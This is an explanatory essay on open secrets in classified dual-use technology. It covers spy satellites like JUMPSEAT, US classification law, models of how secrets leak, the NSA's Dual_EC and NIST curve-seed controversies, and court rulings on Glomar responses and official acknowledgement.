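# Open Secrets in Classified Dual-Use Technology: Rumour, Official Acknowledgement and Restricted Commercial Use

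## What makes a secret technology an open secret?

An open secret is something that people widely know or believe but that the responsible authority still treats as wholly or partly secret. States have many open secrets about technology. Outsiders work out that a satellite or a new kind of aircraft exists, and officials refuse to discuss it or admit only that it exists. Selected companies may meanwhile be building with it. Often the technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so the secrecy also affects ordinary industry and science.

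JUMPSEAT, a family of American spy satellites, is a fairly pure example of an open secret. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and runs spy satellites for the United States, launched eight of them between 1971 and 1987 to intercept foreign communications and signals from weapons tests. It retired the last in 2006. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO Pulls Back the Veil On Cold War-Era Intelligence Satellite Program* dates public awareness of the programme to the 1980s. The NRO did not officially acknowledge it until 28 January 2026, in the news release *Declassifying JUMPSEAT*, which gave the dates of the first and last launches but not the six in between. Without those dates, outsiders still cannot say for certain which launches carried JUMPSEAT satellites, because another programme put relay satellites into the same orbit, as Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who catalogues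 satellites, explained in a post that appears in The Aviationist's *NRO Officially Declassifies JUMPSEAT First Gen Signals Intelligence Satellites* (2026).

### Deep secrets, leaks and declassified facts

An open secret is one that everyone can ask about but the authority will not fully answer questions on. It is at the opposite extreme from a deep secret, which outsiders do not ask about because they do not suspect it exists.

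A leak is the unauthorised release of information by someone who had access to it. Leaks can produce open secrets, but JUMPSEAT could become one largely without a leak, since anyone can watch a rocket launch and track what it leaves in orbit. Disclosure also does not by itself change the legal status of information. In 2019 President Trump posted a photograph of the site of an Iranian rocket accident, apparently a phone picture of a printed reconnaissance image. Presidents have wide powers to release secrets, so "leak" may be the wrong word for this. Civilian analysts deduced from known orbits that an American satellite called USA-224 had probably taken the original image. The government did not declassify the original until 2022, so for three years, it seems, officials still had to handle as secret a picture that anyone could see online.

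Declassification is the formal removal of secrecy from individual facts, so a programme's name can be declassified while its antenna remains classified. The NRO keeps a guide for its reviewers which, according to the Federation of American Scientists, itemises the facts about the agency's history, satellites and products that are now open.

### The vocabulary of classification

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law to people with clearance and a need to know. In the United States, most of it falls under Executive Order 13526, which ISOO (2026), the office that oversees classification across federal agencies, still cited as the governing text in August 2026. An official with the authority to classify must decide that information qualifies before assigning it one of three levels: Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures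 for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) describes the purpose of classification as safeguarding intelligence sources and methods, along with other information that bears on national security.

Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically after 25 years, even if nobody has reviewed them, unless an agency holds an approved exemption. Exemptions can keep records classified for much longer. The NRO's director signed the memorandum that declassified JUMPSEAT 54 years after its first launch.

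A clearance is the government's judgement, after a background check, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a given level. To see a particular secret, the holder must also need it for their job. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, traces this second requirement to the Second World War. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, let people see only the classified information their work required, a practice usually called compartmentalisation. Quist finds that civilian science administrators had adopted it first, in 1940, to persuade sceptical officers that professors could keep secrets, though scientists on the project complained for years that the military had imposed it. Some programmes, such as those for stealth aircraft, add even tighter special access rules.

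The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a separate legal category for nuclear information, called Restricted Data. It covered the making and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear reaction) and the use of that material to generate power. Under a doctrine known as "born secret", information that fits the definition belongs to the category from the moment it originates, even if a private citizen thought of it. Officials don't have to add information to the category; their only role is to remove it.

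Congress put power generation under the same secrecy rules as bombs, which shows how early the dual-use problem arose. Quist, in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, thinks secrecy is of particular concern in science and technology because so much technical information has both commercial and military applications.

### Measuring how deep a secret is

The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the distinction between deep and shallow secrets in *Legal secrets* (1988), which discusses private disputes, such as whether the seller of a house must tell the buyer that the water goes off for twelve hours a day (courts say the seller must). A secret is shallow if the person it is kept from at least suspects that there is something to find out, and deep if that person does not. Someone who suspects a secret can investigate, refuse the deal or demand an answer. Scheppele treats deep secrets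 as presumptively unjust because their targets can do none of this.

In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar Pozen (2010) applies the idea to governments but finds that it needs altering, because a government contains many secret-keepers and the public contains many groups they might keep a secret from. The same programme may be obvious to a few hundred hobbyists, partly suspected by a congressional committee and unknown to everyone else. Pozen therefore treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree and measures it in four ways, using an imaginary CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister as his running example.

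- **How many people know** that something is being hidden. Each additional person is another possible leak, and people who each hold a fragment can pool what they have.
- **What sorts of people know.** A handful of Justice Department lawyers may change the fate of the plot more than a roomful of extra intelligence officers would, because lawyers have a duty to ask whether it is legal and will object if it is not.
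- **How much they know.** This covers whether outsiders realise that officials are withholding something, whether they can sketch its outline, and whether they know how to go about discovering the rest.
- **How soon they know.** If the public learns of the plot the day after the killing, Pozen still counts it as deep, because the chance to influence the decision has gone.

JUMPSEAT was shallow on the first of these by the late 1980s and middling on the third, since outsiders knew about the launches and the orbit but little about what signals the satellites could pick up. It does much worse on timing, because public knowledge came around a decade after the first launch and the official account nearly twenty years after the last satellite stopped working. Both came far too late for anyone who wanted to argue about whether the United States should build such a system. This delay is probably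 typical of secret technology, which takes years to build and tends to become visible only when somebody flies it.

Pozen puts open secrets at the bottom of the scale, as "extremely shallow secrets". The public knows a great deal about them, and the government is aware of this but has not officially confirmed it. In Pozen's example, everyone in Stalin's Soviet Union understood that certain acts could lead to a labour camp, though no published list of those acts existed. The Party wanted people to know this but be unable to say it. The definition at the head of this section is somewhat wider, since it also covers programmes whose existence a government has confirmed but whose details it still classifies, even though outsiders have largely guessed them.

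Measuring how deep a secret is requires first defining the secret, a problem to which Pozen admits having no general answer. In 1944, the fact that the United States was developing new weapons was a shallow secret, because everyone expected that of a country at war, but the fact that the weapons were nuclear was about as deep as a secret of that size can be.

### Five things that can be secret separately

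Much of the difficulty goes away if one asks which parts of a technology are hidden instead of treating it as a single secret. At least five parts can be open or hidden independently of one another.

1. **Existence:** that a programme or device is there at all.
2. **Capability:** what it can do, such as how far it sees or how large an explosion it makes.
3. **Principle:** the scientific effect that it relies on.
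4. **Design:** how the parts fit together, with their shapes, sizes and materials.
5. **Production:** how to make it, including the processes and the practical skill that documents do not convey.

The facts on the list do not always become public in order from the outermost to the innermost, as the atomic bomb shows. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in Berlin in December 1938, laboratories in other countries soon confirmed it, and within a few months many physicists saw that an extremely powerful bomb might be possible. The principle was therefore public before there was any programme to hide, but the programme's existence stayed secret until the United States dropped a bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945.

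American scientists withheld only narrower findings, on their own initiative and before the government asked. One unpublished paper reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which showed that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Quist suggests that the German effort might have gone differently if German scientists had known the American figure. This cannot be tested, but the case shows that a detail worth protecting can stay secret even when every physicist knows the underlying principle.

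The United States lifted the secrecy around its reconnaissance satellites slowly, one layer at a time. Richelson (2007), in *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance*, traces the process through government memoranda. President Carter acknowledged photographic reconnaissance satellites in a speech on 1 October 1978. In 1987 the Reagan administration declassified the fact that they had a particular capability, delivering pictures in near-real time. In 1996 the Clinton administration declassified the fact that the United States collected signals from space. JUMPSEAT, which had collected such signals since 1971, remained officially secret for almost thirty more years.

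A government can acknowledge that a technology exists without acknowledging the agency that runs it. Three days before Carter's speech acknowledging the reconnaissance satellites, the NRO's internal memorandum *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance* (1978) warned staff that the agency itself was "still not officially admissible". The government did not acknowledge the NRO until 1992.

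The layers are also harder to separate in law than in theory. The first draft of the 1946 Act tried to leave basic nuclear science free and restrict only the related technical information. Congress could not find a workable line between the two, and the final Act controlled nearly everything.

### What an official statement adds

When nearly everyone interested already knows about a secret technology, it is not obvious why a government should resist acknowledging it, or why acknowledgement should change anything. Philosophers and game theorists draw a useful distinction between mutual knowledge and common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if every member knows it. It is common knowledge if every member also knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that, and so on without end.

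The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the gap with a puzzle about a barbecue. In one case, two of the diners have sauce on their faces. Neither can see her own face, but each can see the other's, so everyone at the table already knows that at least one person is messy. The cook then announces this fact and says he will keep ringing a bell until every messy diner has wiped her face.

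At the first ring neither messy diner moves, because each thinks the other may be the only one. But a diner with the only messy face would have seen only clean faces and wiped her own at once. Each sees the other sit still and concludes that there must be a second messy face, which can only be her own. At the second ring both wipe. With three messy faces it takes three rings, and so on. The diners already knew what the cook told them, but they could not have started this reasoning without his announcement.

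An official acknowledgement is a public statement that a government stands behind. Journalists, legislators and foreign governments all hear it, and each knows that the others have heard it. Melvin Laird, the US defence secretary, wrote in 1972 that satellite reconnaissance "is widely known", but officials still could not say in public that satellites would catch Soviet cheating on an arms treaty. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, complained in 1974 that officials had to choose between breaking the security rules and looking evasive.

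Berstler's rival account in *The Structure of Open Secrets* fits Colby's complaint rather better. It starts from groups that already have common knowledge. In one example, a mother and son come home, find the father passed out among the bottles, and clean up together without a word. Each knows that the other has seen him too, but neither is allowed to mention it. On Berstler's definition, a fact is an open secret in a group when it is true, most of the group jointly believe it, a social norm forbids acknowledging it, and the belief and the norm are themselves open secrets. Because of this last condition, members cannot discuss the silence either, so they cannot easily argue for ending it or openly cite the fact as a reason for doing anything.

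Government secrecy matches this only in part. Anyone can read the executive order that sets the rule of silence, and newspapers write freely about programmes that officials will not confirm. Cleared officials also talk to one another. This is closer to what Berstler calls an omertà norm, under which members may speak among themselves but must not acknowledge the matter to outsiders.

The effect of an official statement therefore seems to depend on what its audience already knows or believes. A statement about the satellites would have let Colby and his questioners, who all knew about them, use the fact in argument. It would have created common knowledge among people who had read the stories but were unsure how many others believed them. For many others, it would have been evidence that the stories were true, because rumours about secret technology are often wrong.

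### A sequence to test

Secret technologies may come into the open in three stages. In the first, rumour, outsiders become convinced that the technology exists, while the government says nothing or denies it. In the second, acknowledgement, the government admits that the technology exists, and perhaps some of what it can do, but keeps its design and production classified. In the third, restricted production, authorised companies make goods based on the classified technology for approved customers or uses.

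This hypothesis implies that rumour comes before official acknowledgement, so a government announcing a programme nobody had suspected would count against it. It also implies that companies cannot sell the technology until the government has acknowledged it. Nuclear energy, stealth aircraft, satellites, cryptography, thermal imaging and adaptive optics (mirrors that change shape to correct atmospheric blur) differ enough to test the hypothesis fairly.

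The Manhattan Project already poses a problem for the hypothesis. Private corporations worked on it years before the public heard of it, so if a contractor's work inside a secret programme counts as restricted production, the last stage came first. The hypothesis is more interesting if it concerns customers outside the programme that created the technology, but JUMPSEAT is hard to fit even then. By the time the NRO acknowledged JUMPSEAT, commercial satellite operators were collecting intelligence at a level beyond anything it had reached, and The Aviationist reports that the director's memorandum gave this as one reason for the acknowledgement. In that case, commercial use came before official acknowledgement and seems to have helped bring it about.

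## How does a secret programme come to be widely rumoured?

Building a secret aircraft or satellite takes designers, machinists, test crews, guards and accountants, and their number grows as the work moves from drawings to prototype to production. Few of them will talk to a reporter, but one may be enough to start a rumour. Outsiders can also work out a good deal without insiders' help.

### The growing circle of insiders

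*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) calculates how long a group of a given size can expect to keep a secret. The paper examines conspiracy theories such as the faked moon landing, which would need many silent accomplices, but the calculation applies just as well to lawful secrets.

Suppose that *N* people share a secret and that each has a small chance *p* of giving it away in any one year, by accident or on purpose. The chance that one person keeps quiet for the year is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one leak in the year, which Grimes calls φ. Grimes then treats φ as the average number of leaks per year and supposes that leaks arrive at random at that rate, much as radioactive atoms decay. The chance *L* that the secret is out after *t* years is then:

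L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

To find a realistic *p*, Grimes used three scandals that insiders had exposed. The first was PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the US National Security Agency (NSA), which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed after about six years. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after penicillin was known to cure it. The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, which continued for six years after the bureau clearly knew of the problem. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved for *p*. With 30,000 keepers for PRISM and 6,700 for Tuskegee, *p* is about 4 in a million per person per year in both cases. For the FBI, with 500 keepers, it is about 60 times higher. Grimes used the lowest figure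 to favour the conspirators.

If each keeper has a 4 in a million chance of leaking per year, Grimes's formula gives a 32% chance of a leak within ten years for 10,000 keepers and 96% for 100,000. A simpler calculation of the chance that at least one keeper leaks in that time gives 33% and 98%. The results differ slightly because Grimes uses a probability, which cannot exceed 1, where the formula needs an average number of leaks, which can. This matters more for very large groups. With a million keepers, the chance of at least one leak in the first year is 98%, but Grimes's formula gives 63%.

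The original paper also mishandled groups that change in size. When Grimes modelled conspirators dying off, the chance that the secret had come out rose to 38% after 29 years and then began to fall, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced φ*t* with a running total of φ over the years, so the probability no longer falls. This does not change the results for a constant number of keepers, but it does change those for a growing programme. For a programme that grows steadily from nobody to 10,000 people over ten years, the corrected formula gives an 18% chance of a leak. The original would have given 32%, because it treated all 10,000 as present from the first day.

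These percentages are not reliable forecasts, partly because they rest on only three cases. Grimes could use only secrets that had come out, which probably makes *p* too high. Counting the entire staff of the NSA as keepers of PRISM makes it too low, and nobody knows which error is larger. The results also vary widely with the case chosen. For 500 people, the chance of a leak in ten years is 2% on the PRISM figure and 68% on the FBI one. All three cases also involved conduct that an insider might feel morally bound to expose, a motive that someone working on a radar-absorbing coating seldom has.

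The formula also treats leaks as independent. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which applies the same model to the pandemic, calls the process "memoryless", meaning that past events don't affect the odds of a future leak. But people keeping a secret watch what happens to each other, so one disclosure may embolden the next person, or a prosecution may frighten everybody into silence.

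It is also hard to say who counts as a keeper. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and if all of them counted, the formula would give a 63% chance of a leak within three years. But because the work was compartmentalised, most of them did not know they were helping to build a bomb, so the true *N* was far smaller. A programme can therefore add many staff without becoming much easier to expose, if few of them learn what it is for.

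Finally, a single leak often does not end a secret, although Grimes assumes that it does. People were raising ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it went on until Peter Buxtun exposed it in 1972. Leaks about secret technology may have even less effect, because an anonymous account of a strange aircraft is easy to dismiss. Many such leaks probably produce only a rumour.

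### What outsiders can see for themselves

Grimes deliberately leaves out discovery by outsiders, which is how the public learned much of what it knows about JUMPSEAT. Rocket launches and airfields are hard to hide. Until 1995, hikers could look down from public land on the Air Force's secret base at Groom Lake, Nevada.

Legislatures vote on budgets, so a secret programme may also appear in the published accounts, either as a code name with no description or as a gap between a total and the items that should add up to it. This shows that somebody is spending money but not what they are buying. In 1985 the word "Aurora" appeared in a US budget document in connection with aircraft production. The trade press and others then attached the name to a supposed hypersonic spy plane, which enthusiasts hunted for years. Ben Rich, who had run the Lockheed division that built the first stealth aircraft,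 later wrote that Aurora was only a code name for the funding for the stealth bomber competition.

Trade reporters are better placed than most people to notice a secret programme. They follow the same companies for years, so they can see when a manufacturer is hiring engineers for no visible product. Many of their readers also work in the industry and can add or correct details. Trade reporters were among those who published leaks about stealth aircraft shortly before the Pentagon confirmed the technology in August 1980.

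Silence in scientific journals can also reveal a secret programme. American physicists held back their findings on fission, and in early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, looking for reactions to his own work, noticed that the Americans and British had almost stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so.

A gap of this kind set off a wave of rumours in December 2026. While testing unreleased AI models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the NSA urged everyone to move at once to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the agency cited private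 disclosures from AI companies, while a separate government statement that day denied any "immediate and widespread threat".

Neither the government nor the companies named the affected standards. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes an "information vacuum" that people online filled with ever worse guesses. Some thought that the most widely used kinds of encryption had already been broken, and others that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. Anthropic had added to the confusion by publishing an unrelated, purely theoretical attack on some post-quantum methods two days before the NSA's warning. Bitcoin plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

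On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the weaknesses existed but denied that they were an immediate threat. They declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Three days later, Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the weakness was in one version of a widely used type of encryption.

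This was a secret finding by two companies rather than a secret state programme, but it complicates the idea that rumour precedes acknowledgement. People had speculated about AI and encryption the week before, but the NSA's warning gave them much more to speculate about, because the agency told them that there was a secret but not how serious it was.

### Officials who leak on purpose

Sometimes a secret gets out because somebody in authority wants it to. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013) describes a gap between American law and its enforcement. Almost any deliberate leak of classified information is a crime, and presidents regularly denounce leakers. Yet in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act of 1917, the federal government brought only about a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media, eight of them under President Obama. The usual explanation is that leakers are hard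 to identify and that a trial may expose further secrets. Pozen, who interviewed about two dozen current and former officials, thinks the executive branch also tolerates leaks because it benefits from them.

Pozen distinguishes disclosures by how far they have been authorised. A **plant** is a disclosure that the leadership has approved but that looks like a leak to the public. A true leak has no approval. Between them is a large range of partly authorised disclosures, which Pozen calls **pleaks**, such as when an official tells a reporter something because the boss would probably not mind. Pozen believes that pleaks make up most of what people call leaking.

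Plants and pleaks let a government tell the world something without having to answer for it. For example, unnamed officials talked to reporters about the covert American drone strike programme, which shaped opinion about it at home and abroad without the legal and diplomatic risks of acknowledging it. Leaks can also help one part of a large bureaucracy learn what another is doing, and they keep journalists and members of Congress from pressing too hard for formal disclosure.

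Pozen argues that governments tolerate some true leaks because "plants need to be watered with leaks". If prosecutors pursued every true leak, any unpunished disclosure would have to be a plant (an authorised disclosure) or a pleak (a partly authorised one), and foreign governments and reporters would read it as an official statement. Leaving some real leakers unpunished makes authorised disclosures harder to identify.

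The political theorist Sagar, in *Creaky Leviathan*, doubts that this disguise works well. Ordinary citizens may not ask who gains from a story, but foreign intelligence services do, and several American commentators quickly concluded that the White House was behind the drone stories. Sagar also questions whether planting stories breaks the law, since senior officials may have the power to release what they like, which would leave fewer unpunished crimes to explain.

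Sagar's main objection is that governments lack the means to stop true leaks, even when they want to. If the Justice Department routinely demanded reporters' records, leakers would go to publishers abroad, as Snowden did with the *Guardian*. Lie detectors are unreliable, and using them on everybody would damage morale. Pursuing leaks can also damage a government politically. In 2012 the Associated Press (AP) reported on a bomb plot after the White House had asked it to hold the story back. When it emerged that the department had seized the AP's phone records, the newspaper industry's association said that the seizure shocked "the American conscience".

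Pozen and Sagar disagree about why the government seldom uses its powers against leakers. Agencies report only a small fraction of leaks to the Justice Department, which Pozen takes as a sign that they do not much want the culprits caught. Sagar could reply that they have learned not to bother. The use of security clearances favours Pozen, since courts give the executive almost complete freedom to withdraw a suspected leaker's clearance, which needs no trial and attracts much less attention than one, yet such penalties seem to be only slightly more common than prosecutions. But it is hard to see what the NSA gained from Snowden's leaks. Pozen's theory probably works best for routine anonymous briefings, and Sagar's for occasional mass disclosures.

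If many rumours about secret technology start as pleaks, as Pozen's theory suggests, what the public hears depends partly on what officials find it useful to disclose. Officials have more reason to reveal that a new aircraft flies well than that it is late and over budget. Readers of an anonymous story usually cannot tell whether it is a plant, a pleak or a true leak.

### Two suspicions about the NSA

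A rumour can be widespread and long-lived and still be wrong. For years cryptographers suspected the NSA of planting secret weaknesses, or backdoors, in two American encryption standards. They seem to have been right about only one.

The first suspicion concerned Dual_EC, a method of generating the random numbers that computers use to make secret keys. Anyone who can predict these numbers can work out the keys. According to the blog post *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, the NSA developed Dual_EC in the early 2000s, the US standards agency NIST adopted it in 2007, and some important security products later used it.

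Dual_EC relies on two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying a point is easy, but finding the multiplier from the result is, as far as anyone knows, impractical. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. It multiplies *Q* by *s* to produce its output and multiplies *P* by *s* to produce its next secret number. Whoever chose the points could have picked a number *d* and set *P* equal to *d* times *Q*. That person could then take the output, which is nearly all of *s* times *Q*, fill in the few missing digits by trial and error, and multiply the resulting point by *d*. This gives *s* times *P*, from which they could work out the generator's next secret number and everything the generator derives from it.

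In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that Dual_EC_DRBG could contain a backdoor, as the post *Dual_Ec_Drbg backdoor* notes, but they did not show that the NSA held the key to one. In 2013, newspapers reported that documents from Snowden supported the suspicion that it did, and specialists now generally treat the matter as settled. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) states without qualification that the NSA inserted a backdoor. *The strange story of "Extended Random"* is more guarded about backdoors in general, because some innocent explanation nearly always more or less fits the evidence.

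The second suspicion was about a set of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000 and that became standard for digital signatures. The designers derived each curve from a seed, an arbitrary number run through a scrambling function called a hash. This should have prevented anyone from designing a curve to have particular properties. But the NSA supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and someone could in principle try many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only they knew about.

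There was also an innocent story that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made the seeds by hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and had then forgotten the exact words. Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year the cryptography engineer Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, offered a reward for the missing sentences. Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reported the argument that finding them would be a "pretty devastating blow" to the backdoor theory.

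In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from the computer's clock, so there were no sentences to find. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, independently rewrote the procedure and got the same seeds. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, comes from a program started at 01:52:34 Universal Time on 16 August 1997.

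The clock leaves little room for cheating. In the most detailed version of the backdoor theory, which Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described in 2017, the NSA could choose among about 2^70 seeds to find one that produced a curve from a rare weak class. Valsorda calculates that someone free to pick any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first sixteen suitable results from each, would have had only about 2^30 options, roughly a trillion times fewer. Nobody knows why about half the seeds that the procedure accepts never appeared in the standard, but Valsorda's calculation allows generously for this by counting sixteen results for each second.

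The rumour of a backdoor in the curves was almost certainly wrong, and so was the insiders' own account of the joke. The suspicion about the curves had always been weaker than the one about Dual_EC, where outsiders could point to a trapdoor that would work for anyone who held the key. The case against the curves depended on a class of weak curves that no one had found in 25 years of looking, and most practitioners had not taken it seriously.

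The discovery about the seeds does not make elliptic curves safe in general. Valsorda's post recommends the NIST curves over their best-known rival, but it appeared seven weeks before Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed newly found weaknesses. The companies say these weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and would exist whichever seeds the NSA had picked.

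## When and why does a government admit that a programme exists?

Much of the American law on this question comes from one salvage operation. In 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank northwest of Hawaii in about three miles of water. The Soviet navy could not find the wreck, but the US Navy did, and the CIA arranged for the billionaire Howard Hughes to build a ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, to raise it. The cover story was that the ship would mine manganese from the sea floor. The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) summarised later press accounts of the operation in *Military Audit Project v. Casey* (1981). According to those accounts, the ship gripped the submarine in the summer of 1974 and began to lift it, but the hull broke about halfway up and only the forward third reached the surface.

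Before the CIA could try again, burglars broke into a Hughes office in Los Angeles that held documents about the project. The *Los Angeles Times* printed a garbled account in February 1975. William Colby, the CIA's director, persuaded most large American news organisations to hold the story, but the columnist Jack Anderson broke it on 18 March. Colby then advised the administration not to confirm it. Unredacted (2012), the blog of a research group that collects declassified documents, calls this understandable on foreign policy grounds but "infamous" among people who request government records.

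### The Glomar response

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The journalist Harriet Ann Phillippi used it to request records of the CIA's attempts to keep the story out of the press. The CIA would not say whether it had any, and told her that the government's involvement could "neither be confirmed nor denied". OGIS's *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the federal office that mediates disputes over such requests, traces the phrase to at least 1911, when a railway used it to put off the *Boston Globe*. The CIA was the first agency to use it in answer to a records request, and lawyers have called such an answer a Glomar response ever since.

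An agency that withholds a document normally has to admit that it has the document. In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit compared Phillippi to someone who had asked the CIA for a piece of paper reading either "yes, we have such records" or "no, we do not", and had been refused. If either answer would reveal a secret, the agency has to withhold both. It also has to do so consistently, because if it said "no" whenever it had no records and refused to answer only when it had some, requesters would soon learn that a refusal meant the records existed.

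The appeals court reversed a lower court's ruling in the CIA's favour, though later accounts, including Unredacted's, often say it sided with the CIA. Phillippi had conceded that an agency may sometimes refuse to say whether records exist, but she objected that the CIA had justified its refusal only in sealed statements. The judges agreed that the CIA must first explain its refusal publicly, in as much detail as it could, so that she could challenge the explanation. The D.C. Circuit later recounted that the government gave up the refusal in May 1977, after President Carter took office. But according to the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1981), the court held in 1981 that the CIA did not have to disclose the records she had originally requested, which concerned its efforts to suppress the story.

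The government acknowledged facts about the ship one at a time. In August 1975 it acknowledged owning the vessel because of a tax case in Los Angeles, and a White House committee directed that "no further facts" be released. By June 1977 it had acknowledged the CIA's role. In 1981 it still would not confirm what the ship was for, although a Senate committee's report, a memorandum from the National Science Foundation and the French edition of Colby's own memoirs had all mentioned the submarine. Another federal agency had published a brochure describing the ship's ability to lift 8.5 million pounds from 17,000 feet. The government's lawyers argued that the public might still not know the mission's true purpose, and the court allowed the government to keep it secret. The argument had some basis, because *Time* had reported a theory in 1975 that the submarine was a cover story for something else,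 and without an official statement nobody outside the government could entirely rule that out.

### What counts as an acknowledgement

American courts apply a test that they developed in cases about old intelligence files. Jesús de Galíndez, a Basque exile and critic of the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo, disappeared in New York in 1956. The historian Alan Fitzgibbon asked the CIA for its records on him, and the many disputed items included the location of a CIA station. A congressional committee had disclosed in 1975 that the CIA was in the Dominican Republic in 1960 and 1961. The trial judge saw no reason to hide that it had also been there in 1956.

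The D.C. Circuit's *Fitzgibbon v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1990) overturned that part of the ruling. A requester who wants to force out a secret on the ground that the government has already acknowledged it must satisfy three conditions:

1. The information requested is as specific as the information already released.
2. It matches the information already released.
3. It has already become public through an official and documented disclosure.

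Fitzgibbon failed on the second requirement because the committee's disclosure concerned different years from those Fitzgibbon had asked about. The judges pointed out that the CIA's activities in a country, and its relations with that country's leaders, can change a lot in four years.

Read strictly, the test is nearly circular, because it compels a government to release only what it has in effect already released. The judges reasoned that official confirmation gives a fact a different standing from a belief that many people hold. They quoted another court's remark that it is one thing for a reporter to guess or even assert something, and "quite another thing for one in a position to know of it officially" to do so. In *Hoch v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1990), the D.C. Circuit repeated an earlier holding that official confirmation of a widely rumoured fact "might well be new information"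 and could do harm.

According to OGIS, leaks do not pass the test for official acknowledgement, and neither do press remarks by officials who have no authority to speak for the agency. One agency's admission generally does not bind another. A president's statement can bind the CIA, which answers to him, but not every presidential remark qualifies. FOIA Wiki describes a ruling that President Trump's tweets about the FBI and the Justice Department were not an official acknowledgement, because press reports, rather than government documents, had prompted them.

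In January 2010 hackers attacked Google, mainly to get into the Gmail accounts of human rights activists, and the national press widely reported that the company had turned to the NSA for help. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked the NSA for its communications with Google about encryption and security. The NSA gave a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that it had any such records. The D.C. Circuit upheld that response in *Electronic Privacy Info. Center v. National Security Agency* (2012), because any answer might show whether the agency regarded a particular attack, or the security settings of a commercial product, as a threat to government systems. The NSA did not have to show that an answer would do specific harm, the court reasoned, because Congress had settled that point when it passed the law protecting information about the agency's activities.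 EPIC (2012) complained that the collaboration was common knowledge in the press, but no official with the authority to confirm it had done so.

### The CIA and the drones

Ten months later the same court rejected a Glomar response about a programme that officials had repeatedly discussed in public. In January 2010 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had asked the CIA for records on the agency's or the armed forces' use of drones to kill particular people. The CIA had refused to say whether it had any.

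The ACLU pointed to an answer that Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, gave after a speech in 2009, when he was asked about drone strikes in Pakistan. Panetta said he couldn't go into particulars because the operations were covert, but called them very precise and "the only game in town" for disrupting al-Qaeda's leadership. In September 2011 a federal trial judge, Rosemary Collyer, held that this did not confirm the CIA's involvement, though most listeners would have thought it did. The Department of Justice's *Official Acknowledgment* summarises the ruling as finding that Panetta had acknowledged that a programme existed and that he knew something about it, but not specifically that the CIA took part.

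While the ACLU's appeal was pending, officials said more publicly about drone strikes. In January 2012 President Obama discussed them in a live internet interview. That April his counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, said in a speech that the United States carried out drone strikes and that Obama had told officials to be more open about them. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2013), decided on 15 March, the D.C. Circuit reversed the 2011 decision.

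The court's ruling was narrower than the headlines suggested, because it did not decide whether the CIA itself operated drones. The ACLU had asked about all American drone strikes, so by admitting that it held records, the CIA would reveal only that it was interested in the strikes. The Air Force might have flown the drones. The president had already said that the strikes took place, and an intelligence agency would surely be interested in them. Panetta could not have vouched for their precision if his agency had no documents about them. The court concluded that the CIA was asking it to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible".

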